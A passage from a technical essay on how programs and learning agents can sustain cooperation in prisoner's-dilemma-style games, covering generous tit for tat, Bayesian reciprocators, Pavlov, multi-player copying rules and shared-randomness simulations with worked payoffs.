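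Armstrong therefore replaces the minimum with a region of outcomes that the agent accepts, and the agent defects if the predicted outcome lies clearly outside it. Each agent can define such a region simply by demanding a minimum share of the combined gains over mutual defection. With the payoffs used here, an agent that demands half refuses any outcome in which the opponent gets more than it does.

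| Agent 1 demands | Agent 2 demands | Payoff 1 | Payoff 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 2.45 to 3.18 | 2.45 to 3.18 |
| 50% | 50% | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 60% | 40% | 3.18 | 2.45 |
| 60% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 60% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the demands add up to more than 100 per cent, the only outcome that both agents accept is no gain, so both defect. Armstrong concludes more generally that improving an agent against some opponents makes it worse against others. Here, an agent that raises its demand from 50 to 60 per cent gains at most 0.18 against an opponent that demands 40 per cent, but loses 2 against one that demands 50 per cent. It would have to meet the less demanding opponent at least 11 times as often to come out ahead.

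### Refusing by degrees

Total breakdown is a harsh result when two agents differ only slightly about what is fair. Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* proposes that an agent accept an outcome it considers unfair, but only if the opponent also gets less than it would have from the fair outcome. The two can then reach a partial deal, and the opponent has no reason to exaggerate its demands.

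Garrabrant works through an example in *Cooperative Oracles Nonexploited Bargaining*. Each agent thinks it should cooperate 90 per cent of the time while the other always cooperates. With the payoffs used here, each wants 3.1 for itself and 2.7 for the other. For every point by which its own payoff falls short of 3.1, it insists that the other get at least 0.1 less than 2.7. In terms of probabilities, the first agent's condition is

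**p ≤ (1.49 + 1.3q)/3.1,**

and the second agent's is the same with p and q exchanged. The best outcome that meets both conditions is p = q = 0.83, which pays about 2.66 each. Garrabrant's own payoffs are slightly different and lead to 23/30, or about 0.77. Both agents lose something by holding out, but far less than if they had defected. A demanding agent also gets 2.66 against an opponent that only insists on equal treatment, so it would have done better to ask for equality and get 3.

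This condition alone doesn't protect the agent from DefectBot, since it still allows p as high as 0.48 when q = 0. Yudkowsky suggests that an agent stop conceding and defect well before the concessions become that lopsided.

The agents also need something to pick the best outcome that both accept. *Cooperative Oracles* (Garrabrant, 2017) proposes a reflective oracle that does this whenever there are several fixed points. Two exact matchers would then need no ε. A third program that would do better if they defected can't interfere, because the oracle counts a program's payoffs only if the computation involves that program, and neither matcher queries the oracle about the third one. Garrabrant calls this way of deciding which programs are involved "clunky".

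The original aim was to find an improvement on NicerBot, or to prove that none exists. The improved agent would cooperate with itself whichever reflective oracle it had, and no opponent could exploit it even by ε. No response rule can do both, because a rule that never loses anything to DefectBot must respond to q = 0 with p = 0. Mutual defection is then a fixed point for two copies, and some reflective oracle selects it. Garrabrant's proposal avoids this problem by excluding such oracles, but it doesn't settle what a matcher should do against CooperateBot. If the matcher accepts any outcome in which it cooperates no more than its opponent, every p from 0 to 1 is acceptable and Pareto optimal, and the oracle may select any of them.

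## Estimating cooperativeness from repeated play

If two agents play each other many times, each can use the other's past moves to predict how likely it is to cooperate next, even if neither can read the other's code or consult an oracle. Repetition also gives self-interested agents a reason to cooperate, because defecting can lower their payoffs in later rounds. However, moves are noisy evidence, and an agent that copies its opponent's moves will also copy its mistakes.

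### Generous tit for tat

Tit for tat in effect predicts that the opponent will repeat its last move. Generous tit for tat does the same but sometimes forgives. It always cooperates after a cooperation, and after a defection it cooperates with probability g. If the opponent cooperated with probability q in the last round, generous tit for tat now cooperates with probability

q + g(1 − q) = g + (1 − g)q.

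This is the proportional form of NicerBot with ε = g. The last move replaces the single simulated run that the ε-grounded FairBot copies.

Suppose two copies of generous tit for tat play each other, and let μ now be the chance that an error flips an agent's intended move, turning cooperation into defection or defection into cooperation. If the opponent defected with probability s in the last round, the agent intends to defect with probability (1 − g)s. It actually defects if it intends to and makes no error, or if it intends to cooperate and makes one. The total probability is

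(1 − μ)(1 − g)s + μ[1 − (1 − g)s] = μ + (1 − 2μ)(1 − g)s.

In the long run this must equal s, so the shortfall from full cooperation is

**s = μ / [1 − (1 − 2μ)(1 − g)].**

For plain tit for tat, g is 0 and the formula gives μ/(2μ), or one half, the same level as for two ProbabilisticFairBots that sometimes misread their predictions. Rarer errors only delay the decline. With μ = 0.01, two agents that start at full cooperation are halfway to their long-run level after about 34 rounds, and with μ = 0.001 after about 350. The level settles at one half because errors also turn defections into cooperation, whereas a systematic underestimate would bring it to 0. Grim (1996), in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma*, credits Molander with the general result that any amount of noise eventually reduces two tit-for-tat players to the payoff of two random players,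 which is 2 each with the payoffs used here.

A small amount of forgiveness recovers most of the loss. The table assumes that μ is 0.01, except in the last column, which ignores errors.

| Forgiveness g | Long-run cooperation between two copies | Payoff to each copy | Payoff against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.86 | 2.71 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 2.83 | 0.90 |
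| 1/3 | 0.97 | 2.94 | 0.67 |
| 2/3 | 0.99 | 2.97 | 0.33 |

Raising g from 0 to 0.05 gains 0.71 against a copy and loses 0.05 against DefectBot, so it is worthwhile unless more than nine in ten opponents are DefectBots. Raising g from 1/3 to 2/3 gains only 0.03 against a copy and loses 0.33 against DefectBot, so it is worthwhile only if fewer than about 8 per cent of opponents are DefectBots.

### The limit on generosity

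An agent that forgives too readily gives its opponent a reason to defect. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, who study the evolution of cooperation mathematically, gave a formula for the most an agent can safely forgive. Let R be the payoff for mutual cooperation, P the payoff for mutual defection, T the payoff of a lone defector and S that of a lone cooperator. As the documentation of EGTtools, a software library for evolutionary game theory, gives the formula, the limit is

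**g = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.**

With g at or below both terms, an opponent can't gain by defecting once or by always defecting. An opponent that defects once and then returns to cooperating gains T − R. In the next round, it loses R − S unless the agent forgives it, so its expected loss is (1 − g)(R − S). The gain is at most this loss if g is at most the first term. An opponent that always defects gets T when the agent forgives and P when it doesn't, which averages at most R if g is at most the second term.

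With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, both terms equal 2/3, so the limit is 2/3. This matches the earlier limit on ε for the proportional form, because the opponent faces the same response rule in both cases. Errors lower the limit slightly, to about 0.66 when μ = 0.01, because they weaken the link between the opponent's move and the agent's reply. In the common payoff table where a lone defector gets 5, the terms are 1/3 and 1/2, so the limit is 1/3.

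Nowak and Sigmund used that second table in a 1992 simulation of evolution, which Grim repeated with 121 strategies. Each strategy had one probability of cooperating after a cooperation and another after a defection, and none was free of error. After every generation, strategies with higher payoffs made up more of the population. Strategies close to DefectBot spread first, but by the 250th generation an error-prone tit for tat had nearly eliminated them. This allowed more forgiving strategies to spread and replace tit for tat in steps, with g at 0.1, then 0.2, then 0.3, where evolution stopped. Grim notes that an error-free tit for tat would have blocked this change, because a more forgiving strategy does no better against it than tit for tat does.

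The best level of forgiveness also depends on whom the agents meet. When Grim placed the strategies on a grid, where each played only its neighbours and copied the most successful of them, the best strategy appeared to forgive two thirds of defections, twice the limit for those payoffs. This is probably because neighbours tend to be copies of each other, so forgiveness mostly benefits other forgiving agents.

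### Setting an attitude slightly above the opponent's

Generous tit for tat uses only the last move, and its designer has to label one of the moves as cooperation. Steven Damer and Maria Gini, computer scientists at the University of Minnesota, built agents that use the whole history and need no labels. *A Minimally Constrained Environment for the Study of Cooperation* (2008) describes the first version.

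Each agent has an "attitude" A, a number from −1 to 1 that sets how much weight it gives to the opponent's payoff. At 1, the agent values the opponent's payoff as much as its own. At 0 it ignores the opponent's payoff, and at −1 it cares only about coming out ahead. An agent acts as if its payoff were

own payoff + A × opponent's payoff.

The agents play a Nash equilibrium of the game with these adjusted payoffs, but receive the original ones. Each agent estimates the opponent's attitude, adds 0.1 and adopts the result as its own attitude, with a floor of 0 and a cap of 1. This is the additive form of NicerBot with ε = 0.1 and attitudes in place of probabilities. The floor keeps an agent from taking revenge on a hostile opponent, which would lower the agent's own score.

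The agents have to infer each other's attitudes because they can't trust announcements. In the 2008 experiments, a selfish agent gained by claiming a positive attitude and exploiting any opponent that believed it.

The same two agents play a series of games, each with 16 actions per player and random payoffs between 0 and 1. The payoffs are new in every game, so the agents can't learn which action is the cooperative one. The opponent's choice of action depends on its attitude, on what it believes the agent's attitude to be, and on which equilibrium it picks when there are several. The agent tracks all of these with a particle filter, a method that represents uncertainty as a large set of weighted guesses. It starts with 400 guesses, and after each game it multiplies each guess's weight by the probability of the opponent's actual move under that guess. When a few guesses have most of the weight,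 it replaces the set with new guesses close to those few.

In *Learning to Cooperate in Normal Form Games* (Damer and Gini, 2010), two agents with attitudes of 0, meaning no concern for the opponent, averaged a payoff of 0.80 per game. Two with attitudes of 0.2 averaged 0.87, and two with attitudes of 1 averaged 0.90, so a slight concern for the opponent produced most of the gain. Two learning agents playing each other took about 30 games to do roughly as well as two fully cooperative agents. In *Friend or Foe?* (Damer and Gini, 2011), the agent predicted its opponent's moves very accurately after 15 to 20 games.

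Opponents that change are harder to track. In *Cooperation without exploitation between self-interested agents*, Damer and Gini tested opponents whose attitudes and beliefs drifted a little after every game, and others that occasionally replaced both with new random values. Even with very large drift, the agent predicted about as well as if it had named the right action, out of 16, 55 per cent of the time. Sudden changes made predictions worse, and the agent could learn nothing when the probability of such a change exceeded 0.05 per game. At a probability of 0.25, the opponent kept the same values for only four games on average. When opponents both drifted and changed suddenly, the agent predicted poorly but still earned more than it would have without learning.

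### Was the added amount necessary?

These experiments don't show that agents need an upward bias to cooperate. Damer and Gini tried seven added amounts between −0.5 and 0.5 with two learning agents, and report that 0 and every positive amount produced cooperation. Adding 0 makes the agents exact matchers of attitudes. Two exact matchers of probabilities, by contrast, have no tendency toward full cooperation.

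Damer and Gini don't explain the difference, but two features of their setup probably account for much of it. First, the floor itself biases agents toward cooperation. It turns negative estimates into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged, so an agent that makes errors in both directions ends up with a positive attitude on average. Second, payoffs level off once both attitudes reach 0.2 or 0.3, and two matchers whose attitudes wandered evenly between 0 and 1 would spend most of their time above that level. In the prisoner's dilemma, payoffs keep rising until both agents fully cooperate, so the same wandering would reduce each agent's average payoff from 3 to 2.

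Damer (2019) reports in *Cooperation in Games* that a larger added amount brings cooperation sooner. In the random games, a small positive attitude also did not lower an agent's average payoff. When the opponent had a positive attitude, an agent did better with an attitude of 0.1 than with 0, because the opponent could choose an action that was good for both without the risk that the agent would sacrifice the opponent's interests for a slight gain.

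The method would work less well in the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs used here, cooperating costs an agent 1 and gives the opponent 3, so an agent cooperates only if its attitude is above 1/3. Agents with attitudes of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 all defect every time, so an opponent that sees only their moves can't tell them apart. Damer and Gini recognise this problem in the version where a lone defector gets 5 and an agent needs an attitude above 0.66 to cooperate. NicerBot's bias is visible because NicerBot randomises, but an opponent would need about 250 rounds to tell a cooperation probability of 0.25 from one of 0.20 with reasonable confidence.

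Opponents can also take advantage of the bias. Damer points out that an opponent could ignore the agent's attempts to cooperate and do slightly better than against an indifferent agent, without giving anything up. It could also deceive the agent by choosing actions that look generous but give up little in that particular game. The 2008 report adds that the agent never concludes that cooperation is impossible, and keeps trying to be nicer than its opponent, even a hostile one. NicerBot has the same fault against DefectBot.

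### Valuing agents that do likewise

An agent could instead start out hopeful and let the evidence decide. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, call their version the Bayesian Reciprocator. It chooses the action that maximises

**own payoff + b × other agent's payoff,**

where b is the probability it assigns to the other agent's following this same rule. The definition is circular, since each agent values the other to the extent that it believes the other does likewise. With the payoffs used here, a Bayesian Reciprocator cooperates when 3b is greater than 1, so when b is above 1/3. Its initial b is 0.5, which is enough for it to start by cooperating.

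After each move, the agent updates b by Bayes' rule, comparing how likely each type of agent was to make that move. The other types include a Selfish agent, which values only its own payoff, and an Altruistic agent, which always values both payoffs equally. To interpret a defection, the agent has to consider what the other agent believed at the time. A defection by an agent with no reason for distrust suggests selfishness, but a defection in reply to an earlier one may be justified. The agents avoid an endless regress of beliefs about beliefs by reasoning from the moves they have both seen.

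The table shows an example calculated with the paper's formulas and its usual error rate of 0.025. Alice and Bob are both Bayesian Reciprocators, and each initially assigns a probability of 0.25 to each of the other two types. Alice defects by mistake in the first round.

| Round | Alice | Bob | Bob's b for Alice | Alice's b for Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | defects by mistake | cooperates | 0.02 | 0.66 |
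| 2 | cooperates | defects | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 3 | cooperates | cooperates | 0.66 | 0.99 |

Bob believes Alice is Selfish after the first round, so he defects in the second. Alice knows that a Bayesian Reciprocator would have defected and an Altruistic agent would not, so his defection makes her more confident that he is a Bayesian Reciprocator. Her cooperation restores his trust, and they both cooperate from the third round on. Two plain tit-for-tat players would have kept taking turns defecting until the next error.

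NicerBot's upward bias ε stays fixed whatever the evidence, whereas the Bayesian Reciprocator is optimistic only in its starting belief. Against DefectBot, the Bayesian Reciprocator loses 1 in the first round and, apart from errors, nothing after that. A proportional NicerBot with ε = 0.05 loses an average of 0.05 per round, so its expected losses reach 1 after 20 rounds and keep growing.

The Bayesian Reciprocator also responds to what kind of agent it faces rather than to how much that agent cooperates. If it becomes convinced that an opponent cooperates unconditionally, b falls toward 0 and it defects, while NicerBot keeps cooperating with such an opponent. When the two play in private, the Bayesian Reciprocator is slow to recognize an unconditional cooperator because both cooperate from the start. The clearest evidence comes when it defects by mistake and the opponent keeps cooperating.

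### How the Bayesian Reciprocator fared in competition

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues first put it in a population of ten with Selfish and Altruistic agents. In each interaction, one agent could give up some of its own payoff to raise another's by a larger amount. The losses, the gains and the number of options varied at random, so no two decisions were alike. After each generation, a randomly chosen agent copied another's type, with high-payoff agents more likely to be copied, or occasionally switched to a random type.

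When each pair met only once or twice, Selfish agents took over. With three or more meetings, the Bayesian Reciprocator was the most common type. With nine, it beat the Selfish agents as long as fewer than 30 per cent of actions went wrong.

It also succeeded when agents never met the same partner twice, as long as enough others observed each interaction. In that setting, it withstood rates of mistaken action above 20 per cent but lost to Selfish agents once observers misperceived 7.5 per cent of actions. Misperceptions are more harmful because they leave observers with different beliefs that each assumes the others share, whereas everyone sees the same mistaken action.

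In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the Bayesian Reciprocator competed in a population of 100 against strategies including CooperateBot, DefectBot, tit for tat, generous tit for tat and win-stay, lose-switch. Without the Bayesian Reciprocator, DefectBot dominated unless errors were rare, games were long and cooperators gave up little relative to what their partners gained. Under those conditions, win-stay, lose-switch did best when the players moved at the same time, and a strategy called Forgiver did best when they took turns. When the Bayesian Reciprocator was included, it was the most common strategy under almost every combination of conditions tested. The simpler cooperative strategies failed at error rates above 10 per cent, while the Bayesian Reciprocator withstood two or three times that rate. DefectBot still won when games were very short or cooperation brought little benefit.

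The comparison favours the Bayesian Reciprocator because its initial beliefs cover exactly the types of agent in the competition and it calculates with the true error rate, while generous tit for tat has none of this information. The researchers also give a single value for generous tit for tat's forgiveness, 0.66, which is the upper limit when cooperating loses a player 1 and gives the other player 3. If the benefit were only 1.5, the limit would be 1/3, so generous tit for tat may have been too forgiving in the less favourable games. The results are strong evidence that inferring an opponent's type helps when the possible types are known, but weaker evidence that it helps against opponents that fit none of them.

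### Pavlov, which estimates nothing

Pavlov, also called win-stay, lose-switch, needs no model of the other agent. It starts by cooperating, then repeats its last move if the payoff was good (3 or 4 here) and switches if it was bad (0 or 1).

Sarah Constantin's *The Pavlov Strategy* shows how two Pavlov players recover from an error. If one defects by mistake, it gets 4 and defects again, while the other gets 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1, so both switch back to cooperation. With an error rate of 0.01, two Pavlov players cooperate about 97 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as two generous tit-for-tat players with g = 1/3.

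Pavlov also exploits CooperateBot. Once it defects by accident, it gets 4 and keeps defecting until another error makes it switch. In the long run, it defects about half the time and averages about 3.5. Pavlov does badly against DefectBot because neither move scores well, so it alternates between them and averages 0.5, while DefectBot averages 2.5. According to Constantin, tit for tat beats Pavlov only when it starts with a large numerical advantage or when most of the population consists of DefectBots. People seem to do better than Pavlov against constant defectors. In a 1996 experiment by Wedekind and Milinski that Constantin describes, 70 per cent of participants played much like Pavlov, but they eventually stopped cooperating with opponents who always defected.

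In *Pavlov Generalizes*, Demski extends the idea to other games by way of an algorithm by Marden, Young and Pao. Each agent sees only its own payoffs and is either content or discontent:

- A discontent agent acts at random. It may become content after any round, and is more likely to do so the higher its payoff.
- A content agent repeats its last action, apart from rare experiments. If its payoff changes from one round to the next, it will probably become discontent.

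A setting called the experimentation rate controls how easily agents become content. When it is low enough, the agents eventually spend most of their time playing the combination of actions with the highest total payoff, without knowing that there are other agents.

Convergence is extremely slow, however, because the agents settle only when they all become content at about the same time. Suppose a discontent agent becomes content with probability h raised to the power of (4 − its payoff), where h is the experimentation rate. With h = 0.1, each agent becomes content after mutual cooperation with probability 0.1, so both do with probability 0.01. After mutual defection, both do with probability one in a million. Two agents would therefore very probably settle on cooperation, but only after hundreds of rounds of random play. With h = 0.01, they would be even more likely to settle on cooperation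 but would need tens of thousands of rounds. By comparison, two additive NicerBots with ε = 0.05 need at most 20 responses, although they also need accurate predictions.

A high experimentation rate isn't a good solution either, because agents then settle easily, and a bully can exploit them by never offering more than a poor payoff. At a very low rate, agents are so unlikely to settle that others have no reason to treat them well. Demski therefore suggests a moderate rate, even though agents may then settle for a poor outcome. If agents knew in advance what payoff they could reasonably expect, they could settle as soon as they reached it, but a bully could then try to persuade them to expect less.

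Demski also sketches a version of Pavlov for a single encounter, in which an agent predicts its own action instead of the other agent's. If it expects a good outcome, it acts as predicted, and if it expects a bad one, it tries to make the prediction false. Demski says this "doesn't seem obviously good", and thinks the approach based on tit for tat is more likely to hold up.

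## Groups of three or more

With two agents, NicerBot only needs to predict the probability that the other agent cooperates. In a group of three, each agent must predict two others and combine the predictions before it can respond. *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas* lists reciprocity among the things that become harder when more than two players interact. How NicerBot combines the predictions determines whether a small bias still leads to full cooperation.

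Cooper and colleagues use a three-player dilemma. A player who cooperates gives 1 to everyone in the group, including itself, while a player who defects keeps 2. If the three players cooperate with probabilities p, q and r, the first player's expected payoff is 2 − p + q + r. Each player gets 3 if everyone cooperates and 2 if everyone defects, but each gains 1 by defecting, whatever the others do.

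### Three ways to copy two agents

Suppose each of three agents cooperates outright with probability ε > 0 and otherwise copies one of the other two, chosen at random. If the agents cooperate with probabilities p, q and r, then p = ε + (1 − ε)(q + r)/2, so the first agent's shortfall from full cooperation, 1 − p, is (1 − ε) times the average of the other two shortfalls. For the agent with the largest shortfall, that average is no larger than its own shortfall. Its shortfall is then at most (1 − ε) times itself, so it must be 0. Full cooperation is therefore the only fixed point, as with two agents, and the same argument works for a group of any size.

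An agent could instead be stricter. It cooperates outright with probability ε, and otherwise cooperates only if both of the others do, so that p = ε + (1 − ε)qr. At a fixed point, all three agents must have the same probability. (Multiplying each agent's rule by its own probability gives p(p − ε) = (1 − ε)pqr. The right side is the same for all three agents, and no two different probabilities of at least ε give the same left side.) The rule then becomes

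**p = ε + (1 − ε)p²,**

which has two solutions, 1 and ε/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.05, the lower one is about 0.053.

For any ε below one half, the lower fixed point is stable and full cooperation is not. If the other two agents each cooperate with probability 0.99, the chance that both cooperate is only about 0.98. With ε = 0.05, the bias makes up a twentieth of the shortfall from 1, so each revision multiplies a small shortfall by about 1.9. Exact matchers following this strict rule would have p = p², with fixed points at 0 and 1, and would also fall to the lower one. The bias only raises that lower point from 0 to 0.053.

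With three agents, a designer could remove the lower fixed point by raising ε to one half, but the agents would then hardly respond to each other. For n agents that each require everyone else to cooperate, ε must be at least (n − 2)/(n − 1), which is two thirds for four agents and 0.9 for eleven.

The additive form of the strict rule is p = min(1, qr + ε). Below the cap, a shared probability must satisfy p = p² + ε, so

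**p = (1 ± √(1 − 4ε))/2.**

With ε = 0.05, the solutions are about 0.053 and 0.947, and the cap adds a third fixed point at 1. The fixed points at 0.053 and 1 are stable, and 0.947 is a tipping point. If three agents all start above 0.947, their probabilities of cooperating rise to 1. If they all start below it, their probabilities converge to 0.053. The table shows what happens when all three revise at once.

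| Revisions | Proportional form, from 0.99 | Additive form, from 0.94 | Additive form, from 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 1.00 |

Unlike the proportional form, the additive form tolerates small errors at full cooperation. If ε is above one quarter, full cooperation is the additive form's only fixed point. With a smaller ε, the reflective oracle determines the outcome under either form, as it does under exact matching with two agents.

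A lenient agent would cooperate if at least one of the others did. Its shortfall is 1 − ε times the product of the other two shortfalls, so full cooperation is the only fixed point and the agents reach it quickly. But two lenient agents also sustain each other's cooperation when the third is DefectBot. The last two columns of the next table show the results when one of the three agents is DefectBot. All three rules use the proportional form with ε = 0.05.

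| When it doesn't cooperate outright, each agent | Stable level among three | Level of the other two with DefectBot | DefectBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| copies one other at random | 1 | 0.10 | 2.19 |
| cooperates only if both others do | 0.053 | 0.05 | 2.10 |
| cooperates if at least one other does | 1 | 1 | 4 |

A player who faces two lenient agents gets 4 by always defecting and 3 by cooperating, so three lenient agents are not in equilibrium. Random copying is the only strategy that both leads to full cooperation and gives a player a reason to cooperate.

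### Simulations that branch

The strict rule's lower fixed point also appears when programs try to predict each other by simulation. Suppose each program cooperates immediately with probability ε and otherwise runs both of its opponents, which do the same. If ε is small, the calls multiply, as they do when a program in a two-player game simulates itself as well as its opponent.

Let h be the probability that a program ever finishes. It finishes if it runs nothing, or if both programs it runs finish, so h = ε + (1 − ε)h². This is the strict rule's equation with h in place of p. To see which solution applies, Cooper and colleagues calculate the probability that the simulations go at most t levels deep. This probability starts at ε and rises with t, but never passes ε/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.05, it goes from 0.05 to 0.0524 to 0.0526, so about 95 per cent of runs never finish.

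If each program cooperates only when both of its simulations do, every run that finishes ends in cooperation, which explains the match with the strict rule. If endless runs counted as defection, the programs would cooperate with probability 0.053. As in the two-player game, each extra level of simulation acts like one more revision starting from full defection.

Cooper and colleagues show more generally that some runs never finish if each program starts more than one simulation on average. A program that picks one opponent at random to simulate starts at most one simulation, so it finishes with probability 1. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* also mentions this workaround.

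### When one simulation is enough

Copying a random player also deters defection in the three-player dilemma if ε is small enough. Suppose one player defects with probability d while the other two submit random copiers. Each copier then defects with probability d(1 − ε)/(1 + ε), because it may run the defector's program or the other copier, which may itself have copied the defector. With ε = 0.05, this is about 0.905d. The defector gains d from its own defection and loses about 1.81d from the copiers' defections. Cooper and colleagues find that three random copiers are in equilibrium for any ε up to 1/3.

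They add that the players could instead copy in a ring, with player 1 simulating player 2, player 2 simulating player 3 and player 3 simulating player 1. A similar calculation shows that the ring deters defection for any ε up to about 0.38.

At the limit of 1/3, each copier answers a defection with half as much defection of its own. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, find a related threshold for two players that learn. Each player adjusts a number. Increasing it raises the player's own probability of cooperating and also raises the other player's, γ (gamma) times as strongly. With the two-player payoffs used here, players who start near even odds and selfishly adjust their numbers move toward cooperation if γ exceeds one third. Todorov and colleagues leave larger groups to future work, but extending their calculation to the three-player dilemma gives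 a threshold of one half, the same as for random copiers.

Both examples are easy because a player can punish a defector without knowing who defected first. It just defects, which hurts everyone. In another game by Cooper and colleagues, a player needs to know who defected. Players 2 and 3 each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each one that cooperates gives everyone 3, and each one that defects gets 8 for itself and gives the others nothing. Player 1 can do nothing, or it can take 3 from player 2 or player 3 and give it to the other. If players 2 and 3 cooperate and player 1 does nothing, everyone gets 6.

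If player 2 defects, it gains 5. Player 3 can punish it by defecting too, which lowers player 2's payoff by 3, and player 1 can lower it by another 3. Either punishment alone is smaller than the gain, but together they take away 6, more than player 2 gained.

Suppose player 1 simulates player 3 and sees it defect. Player 1 can't tell from this one move whether player 3 was the first to defect or is punishing player 2 for a defection that player 3 saw in its own simulation.

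For example, suppose player 1 simulates each of the others with probability 0.475 and punishes whichever it sees defect, while players 2 and 3 simulate each other with probability 0.95. If player 2 always defects, player 1 punishes player 2 with probability 0.475 and player 3 with probability 0.451. The effects on player 2 nearly cancel, so player 1's punishment lowers player 2's payoff by only about 0.07 on average. Player 3's defections lower it by another 2.85, but player 2 still comes out about 2.08 ahead.

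Player 1 can't solve the problem by simulating one player more often than the other. Deterring player 2 requires player 1's probability of simulating player 2 to exceed its probability of simulating player 3 by more than two thirds, and deterring player 3 requires the reverse. Cooper and colleagues show that the strategy of punishing the player that player 1 did not see defect fails for similar reasons.

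### Giving every simulation the same random numbers

Their solution lets each program see the full history of who did what, without endless branching. All the programs receive the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program then does the following:

1. Count how many numbers come before the first one below ε. This count, T, is the number of earlier steps.
2. If T is 0, choose a move with no history to respond to.
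3. Otherwise, for each earlier step, run all the programs, including itself, on a copy of the list with some numbers removed from the front. Removing T numbers gives the moves at step 1, removing T − 1 gives the moves at step 2, and so on.
4. Choose a move in response to this history, using any strategy for the repeated game.

Suppose ε is 0.05 and the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02. Then T is 3. The program runs every player on the list from 0.02 onward, then from 0.88 onward, then from 0.31 onward. It then has three rounds of moves and chooses its own move for the fourth.

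Branching is harmless here because every simulation stops at the same number, 0.02, and starts closer to it in the list than the program that called it. A program also can't detect that it is being simulated, because a list with some numbers removed looks like any other.

Many of the runs are duplicates. With three players and T = 3, a program that repeated every run would make 63 runs, only 9 of which are distinct. At T = 19, the average value of T when ε = 0.05, it would make about 275 billion runs, only 57 of which are distinct. Cooper and colleagues therefore have the programs store each result and reuse it. Without storage, the expected running time is infinite when ε is below one half, even though the programs finish with probability 1.

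In the punishment game, player 1 can now do nothing until someone defects and then punish whoever defected first. Players 2 and 3 cooperate until someone defects and defect from then on. A player who always defects gains 5 but loses 6 at every step after the first, or 5.7 on average when ε = 0.05. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, and remains one for any ε below 1/6.

In these programs, the small probability ε determines only how long the imagined repeated game lasts, and the chosen strategy supplies the opening move. In Oesterheld's two-player program, ε also supplies the opening move, which is to cooperate.

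### The folk theorem

Folk theorems are results about which payoffs players can sustain in repeated games. Cooper and colleagues prove one for their programs. A player's minimax payoff is the most it can get when all the others choose their strategies to minimize its payoff. For any payoffs that the players could reach by coordinating their moves and that give each player more than its minimax payoff, some set of these programs is in equilibrium and yields those payoffs if ε is small enough. In the punishment game, for example, player 2's minimax payoff is 5, so the cooperative payoff of 6 qualifies.

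The theorem also allows bad outcomes, such as equilibria of the two-player dilemma in which both players get barely more than 1. Oesterheld tells Filan that he has "very mixed feelings" about such results, because the others can do many bad things to a player before its payoff falls to the minimax level. Even the cooperative outcome of the punishment game is not good for everyone, since players 2 and 3 would get 8 each if they both defected and player 1 did nothing. Cooperation is an equilibrium there only because neither of them gains by defecting alone.

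Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, prove a similar theorem using a central device instead of separate programs. The device simulates the players' whole interaction and shows it to them before they act. The simulated players see a simulation of their own, and so on, until the device stops, which it does with a probability of, say, 1 per cent at each level. If only the real players could see a simulation, they would know they were real and would defect. Kovarik and colleagues note that one player could use the device to extort another, for instance by demanding that the other cooperate while they defect whenever the number of simulations is divisible by 10. They expect players to agree to use the device only if it leaves them all better off than the original game.

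The earlier *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) also relies on a shared random signal to stop all the simulations at the same depth. Its programs choose both how to act and whether to reveal private information, such as the strength of a country's army. According to Cooper and colleagues, these programs need to look back only one step because they can read each other's probabilities directly, while their own programs have access only to sampled moves.

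The method requires more coordination than copying a single opponent does, as Oesterheld accepts when Filan points out that players might choose different public sources of random numbers. If players choose different values of ε, the programs still finish, at the first random number below all of those values, but they no longer exactly match a repeated game.

Players could create the shared list themselves. Each would put a random list in its own program, and the programs would add the lists entry by entry, keeping only the part of each sum after the decimal point. If the other players choose their numbers at random, no player can influence the result. Real programs can't contain endless lists, so they would have to generate them from finite random seeds. The shared list would then have a last possible step, and a program that could detect that step could safely defect there. Cooper and colleagues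 hope that with long seeds, finding this step would take too much computation.

### Without shared random numbers

If the programs have no shared list, each can run its simulations on its own private list. The simulations still finish, but each program simulates a different game. Oesterheld describes to Filan how two players might fail to coordinate on punishing a third, Alice. One player's simulations show both of them punishing her, while the other's show everyone cooperating, so only one of them punishes her in the real encounter.

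Shared random numbers matter when a punishment works only if two players carry it out together. In an example by Cooper and colleagues, three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If one defects, he takes 14 and the cooperators get nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. One lawyer can't stop a defector, but if two pirates each hire one, all three pirates get 9. With shared random numbers, two pirates can both hire lawyers whenever they see the third defect, so cooperation is an equilibrium.

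With private lists, pirate 1 can profit by defecting with probability 3/4. Its program bases the decision on the number just after the one that ended the count. Every simulation that another pirate runs ends at the same place in that pirate's list, so to that pirate, pirate 1 appears to defect either at every step or at none. Each of the other two pirates therefore sees a defection with probability at most 3/4, independently of what the other sees and of what pirate 1 actually does.

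The other two both see it and hire the lawyer with probability at most 9/16, in which case Pirate 1 gets 9. Otherwise, Pirate 1 gets 14 three quarters of the time and 10 the rest of the time, an average of 13. Its overall average is 10.75, better than the 10 it would get by cooperating. If the other two punish it by defecting instead, it still gets about 10.66.

The problem disappears when payoffs are additively separable, meaning each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. Whether two punishments happen at the same time then makes no difference. Cooper and colleagues prove that the folk theorem holds for such games even with private lists, if the players can reach the payoffs by randomising independently. The punishment game and the three-player dilemma are additively separable, and so is the two-player dilemma used here, where the expected payoff is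 3q + 1 − p.
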